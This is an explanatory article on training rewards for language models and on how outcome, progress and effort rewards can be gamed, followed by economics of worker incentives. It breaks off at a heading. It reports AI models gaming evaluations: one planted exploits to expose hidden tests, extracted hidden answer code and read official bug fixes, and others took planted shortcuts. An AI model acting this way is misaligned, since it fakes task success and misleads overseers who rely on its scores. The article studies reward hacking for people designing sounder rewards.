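# Rewarding effort and progress instead of outcomes: how such training signals work and whether they resist gaming

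## What outcome, progress and effort rewards measure

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward that rates what it did, and changes so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use it as a late stage in training large language models, after a model has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. They must choose what the reward measures. It can measure the final result of an attempt, the quality of each step, how much closer a step brought the task to completion, or how much work the model did. This choice affects what the model learns and how it could collect reward without doing what its developers wanted.

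One might hope that feedback on effort and progress leaves less room for gaming than a score for the result alone. Researchers have no single name for such feedback and write about it as process supervision, reward shaping or partial credit. Economists have studied the same problem in human workers under incentive theory.

### How a reward changes a language model

Researchers call the model in training the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. For a language model, the action may be the next token (a word or a piece of one). Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts larger units as actions, including tool calls, code edits and steps of a proof. An attempt runs from the statement of the task to the final answer. The return from a given step is the total reward from that step onwards, often discounted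 so that later rewards count for less.

Training repeats a short cycle. The model makes some attempts, a scoring procedure gives them rewards, and an update changes the model's internal weights. In the simplest version, which Bista sets out, the update for one attempt is proportional to

(R − b) × the sum, over all tokens, of ∇ log π(token | everything before it)

Here R is the reward for the attempt and b is a baseline, usually an average. The gradient term for each token is the change in the weights that would make that token more likely. R − b estimates the advantage, which is how much better the attempt did than the policy's average. The update makes every token in the attempt more likely if R − b is positive and less likely if it is negative, regardless of whether that token was a good choice.

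The baseline has to come from somewhere, and a common method takes it from other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method as group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, and the advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

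When the reward covers only the final result, every token in an attempt receives the same value. Bista argues for comparing rewards with a group mean because tasks differ in difficulty. A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard theorem and poor on easy arithmetic, and the group mean adjusts for this.

If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, the formula gives each an advantage of zero, so the group provides no training signal. *RePO* (2025) observes that this happens especially on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies the advantages on tasks where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Only relative differences within the group count, so multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the advantages.

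### One coding task under different rewards

Suppose a model is asked to write a program that should pass ten hidden tests. The model makes three attempts. Attempt A passes seven tests after 20 tool calls, B passes three after 100, and C passes all ten after 15. The table gives three possible rewards for each attempt, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Attempt | Tests passed | Tool calls | Outcome reward | Partial credit | Effort reward |
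|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 20 | 0 (−0.71) | 0.7 (+0.12) | 0.20 (−0.64) |
| B | 3 | 100 | 0 (−0.71) | 0.3 (−1.28) | 1.00 (+1.41) |
| C | 10 | 15 | 1 (+1.41) | 1.0 (+1.16) | 0.15 (−0.77) |

(The advantages use the standard deviation that divides by three, the number of attempts. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the convention varies and affects the estimate, as do the size of the group and the variety of its rewards.)

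The outcome reward depends only on the final result, and here it is all or nothing. A and B both earn zero, although A came much closer. Partial credit is the share of the task the attempt finished, here the fraction of tests passed.

An effort reward grows with the amount of work, whether or not the work helped. At 0.01 per tool call, it ranks B, the worst attempt, first. The resulting advantages would push the model towards B and hardest away from C, the only program that works. Changing the reward per call would not help, because GRPO removes the scale. Adding the outcome reward to the effort reward helps only a little. C then earns 1.15 and B earns 1.00, so B would rank first again if it made sixteen more pointless calls.

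A step reward also scores what happens within the attempt, but it depends on a judgement of each step's quality. The judge is often a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score the steps of a solution. Suppose a judge gives one point for a sound tool call and nothing for an idle one, and finds 14 sound calls among C's 15 and 40 among B's 100. Which attempt scores higher then depends on how the points are combined. Bista defines the process reward as a sum over steps, which would give B 40 points and C 14. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a comparison of step and outcome rewards in small models, uses the proportion of correct steps, which would give B 0.40 and C 0.93. Summing the points can therefore unintentionally turn a step reward into an effort reward.

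A progress reward equals the change in some measure of how close the task is to completion. If A's twelfth call raises the number of passing tests from four to seven, that call earns 0.3. A call that breaks two tests earns −0.2, and a call that changes nothing earns zero. If the attempt starts from zero and rewards are not discounted, these changes add up to the final share of tests passed. For A, the total is 0.7, the same as its partial credit, but A receives progress rewards after each call instead of a single reward at the end.

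The timing of rewards only helps if the training method uses it. *DeepSeekMath* describes a second version of GRPO that does. In this version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps from that token onwards, so the token gets no credit for steps already completed. Researchers call frequent or graded feedback "dense" and a single verdict at the end "sparse".

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

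All of these numbers stand in for what the person who asked for the program wants, which is a program that works, and ten tests cover only a sample of what "works" means. Bista warns that a reward for the pass rate invites gaming when the tests are incomplete. Researchers distinguish the proxy reward, which training maximises, from the true reward, which expresses what the designer wanted. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high proxy reward but a low true reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as agents exploiting shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements but violate its purpose. In a well-known example, a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. Goodhart's law is the general observation that optimising a proxy measure tends to make it a worse measure. It is named after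 the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

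J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Ties do no harm.

If the true reward for the coding task is passing all ten tests, the effort reward is hackable, because B scores higher than C on effort but lower on the true reward. Partial credit is also hackable, even though it never reverses the true order among A, B and C, because a policy can mix them. A policy that produces C half the time and B the other half earns 0.65 in expected partial credit, while one that always produces A earns 0.70. Training that moves a policy from this mixture to A therefore raises its partial credit while the share of its programs that pass all ten tests falls from half to zero.

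Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is nearly unavoidable. Their theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A reward is trivial if all policies in the set being considered do equally well under it, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank those policies in the same order. If the set contains an open set (roughly, a region where the action probabilities can change slightly in every direction), then two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The version in the abstract is stronger and seems to require one reward to be constant, but the theorem also allows equivalent rewards.

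Expected return is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions do not point in the same direction, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other, and an open set of policies leaves room to make that change. The set of all policies contains an open set. So does the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy return, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. A designer therefore cannot rule out this conflict by assuming that training will only produce good policies.

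If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has some proxy that is non-trivial, not equivalent to it, and still unhackable. That doesn't mean the proxy is easy to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. A proxy that rewards it for only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards it for only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

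Giving the same reward for every room can also fail when the rooms differ in value. An equal reward is unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the last is worth 3, because the other two together then earn more reward than it does despite being worth only 2.5. Partial credit that counts every test as a tenth of the task carries the same risk when one test checks the main function and the others check trivial details.

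The theorem uses a definition that Skalse and colleagues themselves call arguably too strict. They also stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking, and cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built imperfect proxies by hand and saw hacking in five of nine settings. The definition also treats a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward the same as the reverse, although the first poses little danger. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that it is too restrictive to clear only rewards equivalent to the true one, and proposes that hacking has occurred when the true reward falls below a set threshold.

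More basically, the theorem doesn't help choose between kinds of reward. Any outcome, step, progress or effort reward is hackable in this sense unless it ranks policies exactly as the designer would. Experiments are needed to show which of these rewards models actually game, and how badly.

### Why designers want more than the outcome

An outcome reward is at least meant to measure what people want. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on adding step rewards to GRPO, describes outcome rewards as reliable and difficult to hack when the checker is trustworthy. But they carry little information. If the group had contained only A and B, both would have earned 0, so both advantages would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from 120 tool calls. Partial credit would still have given them different scores. An outcome reward also gives a whole attempt a single number. In Bista's example, a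 200-token solution has a wrong answer, and the reward doesn't show which step went wrong.

A correct answer can also come from incorrect reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study of mathematical problem solving, notes that checking final answers gives poor supervision in such cases. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* similarly says that training on outcomes alone can raise accuracy while leaving the reasoning brittle or inconsistent.

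Models can also game tests outright. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. It uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

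The time horizon therefore depends on what one does with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The gap between the first and the last still matters, because a naive outcome score is the one in the last row, which counts a pass however it was achieved. METR was testing a finished model, so the figures show what an outcome reward would have reinforced, but not which training signal produced the behaviour. If C had reached ten out of ten by reading the expected answers from a file, its row in the coding example would look the same, and training would make reading the file more likely.

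Roth and colleagues planted shortcuts in text-based games, such as a hidden file with the solution or an exploitable bug in the game's source code, and had twelve models play runs of three games. On average, the models took a shortcut in 17.2% of runs, with individual models ranging from 8.5% to 28.5%. In a separate experiment with five models and three puzzles, most of the models hacked more on harder versions. These experiments also tested finished models, but the results suggest a problem for training with sparse rewards. On a task so hard that honest attempts nearly always fail, an attempt that cheats may be the only one in its group to earn any reward, and GRPO would then give it all of the positive advantage.

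### Harder to hack, or easier?

Textbooks disagree on whether finer feedback makes rewards harder to hack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists outcome reward models, which score the final answer, as "Easier to hack" and process reward models as "Harder to hack". Bista (2026) says that process rewards give denser feedback but are "easier to hack if mis-specified".

One argument that process rewards are harder to game is that a judge who reads every step can refuse credit for bad reasoning, even when it leads to a correct answer. A check on the final answer alone would reward that solution. Roitman adds an argument from reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide learning. If the added reward follows changes in a "potential", a number that measures how promising the current state is, then the policy that was best for final correctness remains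 the best. Roitman suggests using the fraction of valid reasoning steps as the potential and considers this a principled basis for process reward models (PRMs). The guarantee applies only to rewards of that form, which a raw score for each step may not have. It also covers only which policy is best, and training may stop at a worse one.

However, the process reward models (PRMs) that judge steps can themselves be gamed. *VeriGate* points out that they are learned models, not ground truth, so they can also be biased and badly calibrated. Bista warns that if a PRM gives high scores to steps that merely look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports such a failure when a model was trained to edit videos and step rewards had a fixed weight. After the thirtieth update, the process reward kept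 rising while the outcome reward fell. The trained model reached its interaction limit before delivering a result in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for a model trained on the outcome alone.

Some of the contradiction arises because the sources compare step rewards with different alternatives. Roitman's table compares one learned scorer with another. Bista and *VeriGate* consider an outcome reward that comes from a verifier, such as a program that runs the tests or compares the answer with a known solution. Roitman, too, holds that these rule-based checks substantially reduce hacking compared with learned reward models, although models can still exploit formatting tricks and edge cases or memorise the tests. A step reward could therefore be harder to hack than a learned score for the final answer but easier to hack than a good test suite.

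## Rewards for the amount of effort

The most literal way to reward effort is to give a reward for each unit of work, such as a token, a line of reasoning or a tool call. This has some appeal for tasks that need persistence. A model that searches the web may have to rephrase a query many times before it finds the right page, and an outcome reward gives it no credit for the earlier searches. A reward for each call encourages the model to keep looking, but it also encourages calls that find nothing.

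Suppose an attempt earns V if it succeeds, plus c for every tool call. If one more call changes the probability of success by Δp, it changes the expected reward by

c + V × Δp

A useless call leaves the chance of success unchanged (Δp = 0) but still adds c to the reward. A harmful call also raises the expected reward if it lowers the chance of success by less than c/V. With V = 1 and c = 0.01, the rate in the ten-test example, that threshold is one percentage point. The reward therefore favors making more calls, up to whatever limit the developers have set. If each call instead subtracted k from the reward, only calls for which V × Δp is greater than k would raise the expected reward.

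Making c small does not solve the problem, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the rewards differ only by the number of calls, and GRPO turns even a tiny difference in reward into a full-sized advantage.

### A search bonus tied to the answer

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, tried to encourage searching without paying for it unconditionally. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, to answer hard questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. Another language model gives the final answer a grade y of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the accuracy reward is 0.9y. The attempt also earns

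bonus = min(0.005 × tool calls, 0.15) × accuracy reward

The first factor reaches its maximum at 30 calls, so further calls add no reward. The multiplication works as an outcome gate, a rule that gives an intermediate reward only if the final result is good enough. A wrong answer therefore gets no bonus, however long the search was.

| Grade y | Reward with no calls | Reward with 30 or more calls |
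|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.259 |
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.518 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.776 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.035 |

The bonus for searching more is too small to make up for a worse answer. An answer graded 0.75 earns at most about 0.776, while a fully correct one earns 0.9 even with no search calls.

The model can still pad a correct attempt with pointless calls. Finding the right answer in five calls earns 0.9225, and 25 more calls would raise that to 1.035. Each of the first 30 calls adds 0.0045 to the reward for a fully correct answer, so an extra call raises the expected reward even if it lowers the chance of success by a little under half a percentage point. Nong and colleagues subtract 0.05 for each repetition of content they detect, about the reward for eleven calls, but pointless searches with fresh wording might escape this penalty. They also cap the total reward but don't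 give the cap's value. If it were 1, a fully correct answer would stop gaining reward at 23 calls.

The remaining incentive is small in raw reward, but comparing attempts within a group strengthens it. Nong and colleagues sample 16 attempts per question and normalise the rewards as GRPO does. Suppose all 16 answers are fully correct and free of penalties, with eight attempts making 15 calls and eight making 30. The attempts with 15 calls earn 0.9675 and those with 30 earn 1.035. After normalisation, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half the answers had been wrong.

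Training raised the model's accuracy on all three web search tests, from 51.1% to 59.8% on XBench, from 32.0% to 35.9% on WebWalkerQA and from 36.4% to 38.5% on BrowseComp-ZH. The trained model also wrote 38% fewer tokens of its own per attempt. We don't know how much the bonus contributed, because none of the ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system) removed it. Halving the amount of text the model could hold in its context cut the XBench score to 22.8%. Keeping every search result in the context, instead of only the latest five, cut it to 49.6%.

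The number of calls also depended on whether the system kept old results. With the same bonus, the model averaged 54.9 calls per attempt when the system hid old results and 29.5 when it kept them. Many of the 54.9 calls came after the thirtieth and so earned nothing directly. The model also lost evidence more often in longer searches. Nong and colleagues examined 55 attempts in which the system had hidden a result containing evidence for the answer. The model's reasoning had preserved the evidence in all 23 attempts with up to 40 calls, but in only 21 of the 32 longer ones.

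### Paying for lines of reasoning

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, looked for padding directly. They had a language model write 50 candidate reward functions for grade-school mathematics problems and used each to train a three-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps. Every run also included three fixed rewards for correct format and correct answers.

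The best-performing candidate gives an attempt 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, 2 for two and 1 for one, whatever the lines contain. An attempt with no reasoning loses a point. The model trained with it answered 64.9% of 1,319 test problems correctly, compared with 43.8% for a model trained with the fixed rewards alone. Ahmadi and colleagues chose this candidate by its score on those same problems, so 64.9% probably overstates the model's accuracy somewhat.

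The fixed rewards keep the number of reasoning lines from outweighing the correctness of the answer. An exactly correct answer earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 1.5. With the reward for reasoning lines added, a correct answer with one line earns 4 points, and a wrong answer with three lines earns 1.5.

Ahmadi and colleagues call the line reward a textbook target for padding, but they did not find the simplest form, padding with empty lines. The trained model wrote 6.13 lines on average (median 6), well above the three that earn the full reward. Responses with correct answers averaged 6.47 lines and those with incorrect answers 5.51. Arithmetic appeared in 63% of the lines in the correct group and 51% in the incorrect group. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that padding with empty lines would have made the two groups look alike or reversed the difference.

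This is weak evidence that the reward resists gaming. The code skips blank lines, so adding them could never have raised the reward. Repeated or trivial lines would have raised it, and comparing correct with incorrect answers would not necessarily expose them. Lines beyond the third add no reward, so an average of six shows little about how the model responds to the reward. Ahmadi and colleagues give no line count for the model before training or for the model trained without this reward. If the model already wrote three lines nearly every time, the reward would rarely have distinguished one attempt from another and would have put little pressure on the model to pad. They acknowledge that their audit does not rule out subtler hacks.

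### Charging for excess work

Two of the 50 candidates rewarded brevity, which discourages padding, but the models trained on them solved few problems. One gave 3 points for reasoning between 100 and 400 characters long and took away a point otherwise. The trained model cut its derivations short and answered only 9.4% of the problems correctly. The other gave 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning and smaller bonuses for longer correct reasoning. The model wrote almost no reasoning and then an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to 3.0%.

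Ahmadi and colleagues blame strong penalties that do not depend on correctness. That explanation fits the character limit but not the 30-word bonus, which did require a correct answer. Their more detailed explanation is that the model learned to be brief before it learned to solve the problems, and then hardly ever produced a correct answer that could earn the bonus. Requiring a correct answer is therefore little help when the model rarely produces one.

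A designer can instead reward a moderate amount of work. *SearchArt* (2026), from Huawei Cloud's post-training team, describes a search agent that persistently searched too much. Many of the attempts that exceeded the context limit did so because the agent repeated searches that found little, not because its tools were faulty. The team added a penalty for redundant tool use, and its reward also includes a term for the number of turns.

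That term depends on the share of the permitted turns that an attempt uses. It rises from −1 for very short attempts to 1 at a chosen threshold, stays there over a plateau, and then falls back to −1 for an attempt that uses every turn. The thresholds are shares of the maximum number of turns, not of the number the question needs, so a model that could answer an easy question in two turns would gain by adding more until it reached the plateau.

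The Huawei team adds this term to the outcome reward with a weight λ₂, whether or not the answer is correct, so a wrong answer of the preferred length earns λ₂. If a correct answer earns 1, it scores higher than any equally well-formatted wrong answer, whatever their lengths, as long as λ₂ is below 0.5. The team's training method also discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. This removes the case in which LexiHorizon is most exposed to gaming, where the amount of work alone decides which attempts to reinforce. In the remaining groups, correct attempts can still earn different amounts for their length.

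*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo's AI lab, measures efficiency relative to the task. The model operates phone apps, and another language model judges how many sub-goals the task needs and how many the attempt reached. The reward for an attempt is

0.5 × (sub-goals reached / sub-goals needed) + 0.5 × (sub-goals needed / steps taken)

The left-hand term gives partial credit, and the lab intends the efficiency term to discourage detours. But the efficiency term depends on the sub-goals the task requires, not those the attempt reaches, so an attempt can score well on it by stopping early. The table shows the reward on a task with five sub-goals, with and without the efficiency ratio capped at 1.

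| Attempt | Sub-goals reached | Steps | Reward as written | Reward with the ratio capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct success | 5 | 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Success by a long detour | 5 | 20 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Long attempt, partly successful | 2 | 20 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Stops at once | 0 | 1 | 2.500 | 0.500 |

Under the formula as written, giving up after one step earns two and a half times as much as a perfect run. The lab mentions no cap in its descriptions of the reward and the training. Yet the model evidently did not learn to give up, since reinforcement learning on real phones raised its success rate from 74.9% to 82.0% on the lab's basic benchmark. The code may contain a cap that the formula omits, or other parts of the training may have prevented the problem, such as the separate ratings for each step or the penalty for moving far from the starting model. The lab's experiment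 on the reward compared ways of judging attempts and did not test the efficiency term. Even with a cap, giving up at once would earn more than a long attempt that reached two sub-goals, which is a poor incentive on hard tasks.

Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, treat effort only as something to penalize. The natural starting point is a reward of R − λT, where R is the reward for the task, T is the number of tokens and λ is the penalty per token. They point out that a fixed λ penalizes hard problems too much, because those problems need more tokens. Their method therefore sets a token limit for each problem based on the model's own correct attempts.

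The prompt states how much effort to spend, as a fraction r between 0.2 and 1, and the model makes 16 attempts. A correct answer earns 1 if its length is below

r × 2.5 × the average length of the correct attempts

and earns nothing otherwise. At full effort, a correct attempt can be up to 2.5 times as long as the average. At r = 0.2, it must be less than half as long. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length, so the model gains neither by padding nor by giving up quickly.

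On mathematics problems, trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters needed 1.9 to 3.7 times fewer tokens than the models they started from to reach the same accuracy. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model at full effort, the easiest half of the problems took about a fifth of the tokens. The limit comes from the model's own correct attempts, so it would be higher if all of them contained padding. In practice, the reasoning became shorter during training.

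### How much effort is useful work

Many commercial models now have an effort setting that lets users request more reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who disclose how they train these settings mostly use rewards that depend on length. The developers of Kimi K3, for example, penalise attempts that exceed a token budget for the problem. The settings also let researchers compare effort with useful work, because the same model can attempt the same task at several levels.

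Sun and colleagues did this with eight models and four benchmarks. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the extra-high setting, and its average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. A reward for effort would have been much larger for the same successes.

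The effect of rewarding effort also depends on how effort is measured. On tasks that it solved at every reasoning level, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning switched off and 5.4 at low effort. Rewarding each call would therefore favour switching reasoning off, while rewarding each reasoning token would favour leaving it on, even though both settings solve these tasks.

Extra effort can also go into finding a shortcut. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, a software project's history could contain the official fix for the bug. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and in 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, and it still tried to look up answers online in 68.2% of tasks. Rewarding the number of calls or tokens would also reward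 this searching.

Models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at extra-high effort that it had failed at high effort, and failed eight that it had solved. This is not good evidence that the extra effort did harm, because Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting. When they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict.

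In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) define waste as content that can be removed from an attempt without losing useful work. This includes restated information, repeated lookups, filler, and detours that looked reasonable at the time but proved unnecessary. A language model marked these passages in the records of six leading models and classed about 18% of the output tokens as waste. On more than 45% of tasks, one agent wasted more tokens than another used in total to solve the same task.

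A language model assigns these labels, so Zeng and colleagues tested them by deleting text labeled as restatement or filler from Kimi K3's reasoning while it worked. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, deleting 41% of the reasoning raised the success rate from 89.0% to 89.5%. On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of unfamiliar tools, deleting 46% lowered the rate from 65.0% to 62.3%. Deleting all of the reasoning lowered the rates to 73.0% and 56.0%, respectively. The labels were less reliable early in an attempt. In a separate test on MCP-Atlas, deleting text labeled as waste after the first turn lowered the success rate from 75.3% to 65.6%.

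Most of the extra reasoning at high effort was not waste in this sense. At maximum effort, Kimi K3 produced 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort, and the judge considered 66% of its reasoning useful. Yet going from high to maximum effort did not measurably improve the success rate. Of the additional tokens, 81% went to tasks whose outcome did not change, and only 12% went to tasks that changed from failure to success. Going from low to high effort raised the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%, but even then 69% of the extra tokens went to tasks whose outcome did not change.

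Filtering out obvious padding would therefore not turn an effort reward into a reward for results. Zeng and colleagues saw this most clearly when they cut off the agents' internet access. The agents kept retrying installations and looking for other ways to reach the unavailable resources. Their output rose substantially, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge rated many of the retries as reasonable.

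## What happens when people are paid or praised for effort

Employers, like the judge of an agent's retries, can see activity more easily than progress. Economists study this as moral hazard, the problem of giving incentives to someone whose actions are partly hidden. An employer who pays only for results exposes the worker to luck, and a worker who dislikes risk will want extra pay to accept that. A fixed wage removes the risk, but also the financial reason to work harder. Paying for signs of effort might avoid both problems.

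### When a sign of effort is worth using

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when such signs are useful. In his model a worker chooses a level of effort, a, which the employer cannot see. Effort and chance together produce a payoff x. The employer may also see a signal y, such as a supervisor's report. Let f(x, y; a) be the probability of seeing x and y together when effort is a. The signal is uninformative if this probability splits into two factors,

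f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

because effort then appears only in the factor that leaves out y. Once the employer knows x, learning y gives no further evidence about effort. Holmstrom proves that a contract using y can make both sides better off if and only if the probability does not split in this way. Even a very noisy signal has some value, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use.

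In his example, a repairman's care determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down, but the machine can also fail because of a part the repairman doesn't control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when that part was at fault. The owner can save money by investigating only after bad results, or at random, and the signal is still informative.

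*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports that economists regard the principle as the most robust result in the study of moral hazard, but real contracts often don't follow it. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of chief executives' bonuses, which often don't account for how other firms in the industry did, even though a rise in oil prices helps nearly every oil company.

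The theorem, which seems to favour rewarding effort, assumes that the worker makes only one hidden choice, how hard to work. Hours at a desk are good evidence of effort as long as the people who sit there longest also work hardest. Once an employer pays for the hours, people can collect the pay by sitting there without working. Working to raise the chance of a result differs from signalling effort, which shows others (or oneself) that one tried. Someone who makes one half-hearted phone call and notes it down is signalling effort. The model needs at least two kinds of action to represent the choice between working and signalling.

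### Paying for one task among several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) supplied such a model. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but measure curiosity and creative thinking badly, so a bonus for scores may lead teachers to put less effort into what the tests miss. It can also encourage cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving her pupils test answers to improve her performance rating.

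Suppose that a test measures basic skills perfectly, that nothing measures thinking skills, and that teachers put some effort into both. The model then gives the best bonus per unit of basic skills as

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills. C₁₂ measures how much harder effort on one makes effort on the other for the teacher, and C₂₂ measures how quickly teaching thinking skills gets harder as the teacher does more of it. If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, the school should pay only half of what basic skills are worth to it, even though it can measure them without error. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should exceed B₁.

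A simpler case shows how abruptly effort can move. A worker has T hours to divide between useful work, which pays b per hour, and visible activity, which pays a per hour and produces nothing. With v hours of visible activity, the worker earns

b(T − v) + av = bT + (a − b)v

The worker earns the most by spending no time on visible activity (v = 0) if a is less than b, and all T hours on it if a is greater than b. For example, if a is $21 and b is $20, the worker earns $168 for an eight-hour day of visible activity, and the employer gets nothing.

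Keeping a below b is enough only because every useful hour here pays the same. Suppose instead that u hours of useful work produce 2√u units of output, so each further hour adds less, and that the employer pays $2 per unit. A worker who spends all nine available hours on useful work produces 6 units and earns $12, an average of $1.33 an hour. If visible activity pays $1 an hour, the worker earns the most, $13, by spending four hours on useful work and five on visible activity, and output falls to 4 units. Visible activity draws time away from useful work whenever it pays more than the last useful hour earns, which here is 67 cents.

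Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is sometimes to pay no bonus at all. In one of their examples, nobody can measure a building contractor's attention to detail, but anyone can check whether the job finished on time. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the contractor doesn't mind doing a certain amount of work, a fixed price does better than any bonus for finishing early, because the bonus would move all of the contractor's attention to speed. An employer can also restrict competing activities, or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Holmstrom later described this move from narrow pay for performance to the whole range of a worker's tasks in his 2016 Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*.

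### Paying pupils for books, tests and grades

*Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports randomised trials in three American school districts. In Dallas, second graders earned $2 for each book they read, up to 20 a semester, if they scored at least 80% on a short quiz about it. Dallas was thus paying for an input to learning, while New York and Chicago paid for outputs (test scores and course grades). Each trial lasted a school year and randomly assigned whole schools to receive payments or not. The table shows the effects on separate, unpaid tests in standard deviations (a measure of how much pupils' scores vary), with standard errors in brackets.

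| Trial | Payment | Pupils | Reading | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, second grade | $2 per book | 3,718 | 0.012 (0.069) | 0.079 (0.086) |
| New York, fourth grade | Up to $25 per test | 15,883, including seventh grade | −0.026 (0.034) | 0.062 (0.047) |
| Chicago, ninth grade | Up to $50 per course grade | 7,655 | −0.006 (0.028) | −0.010 (0.023) |

None of these effects, nor those for New York's seventh graders, is distinguishable from zero. Fryer designed the trials to detect effects of 0.15 or more, so smaller gains could have gone undetected. Payment did not even raise scores on the tests that New York paid for. Among seventh graders, scores on the final paid maths test fell by 0.115.

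The case for paying for inputs rests on a subgroup. Dallas pupils who took their reading test in English gained 0.173 (0.069), while those in bilingual classes, who took a test in Spanish, scored 0.118 (0.104) lower. The bilingual pupils showed no gain even though they did more of the paid activity, reading 15.3 books on average against 9.9. Fryer suspects that reading in English crowded out their academic Spanish, but he had no decisive test of this.

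Fryer's 2010 working paper went further than the published article, concluding that paying for inputs raises achievement and paying for outputs does not. It also covered a programme in Washington that paid for attendance, good behaviour and similar things. The Institute of Education Sciences (2010), the US government's education research body, lists this programme and the one in Dallas as input experiments. The published article leaves Washington out and only speculates that paying for inputs works better. The comparison is between cities whose pupils differed in age and many other ways.

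### Why paying for inputs can work better

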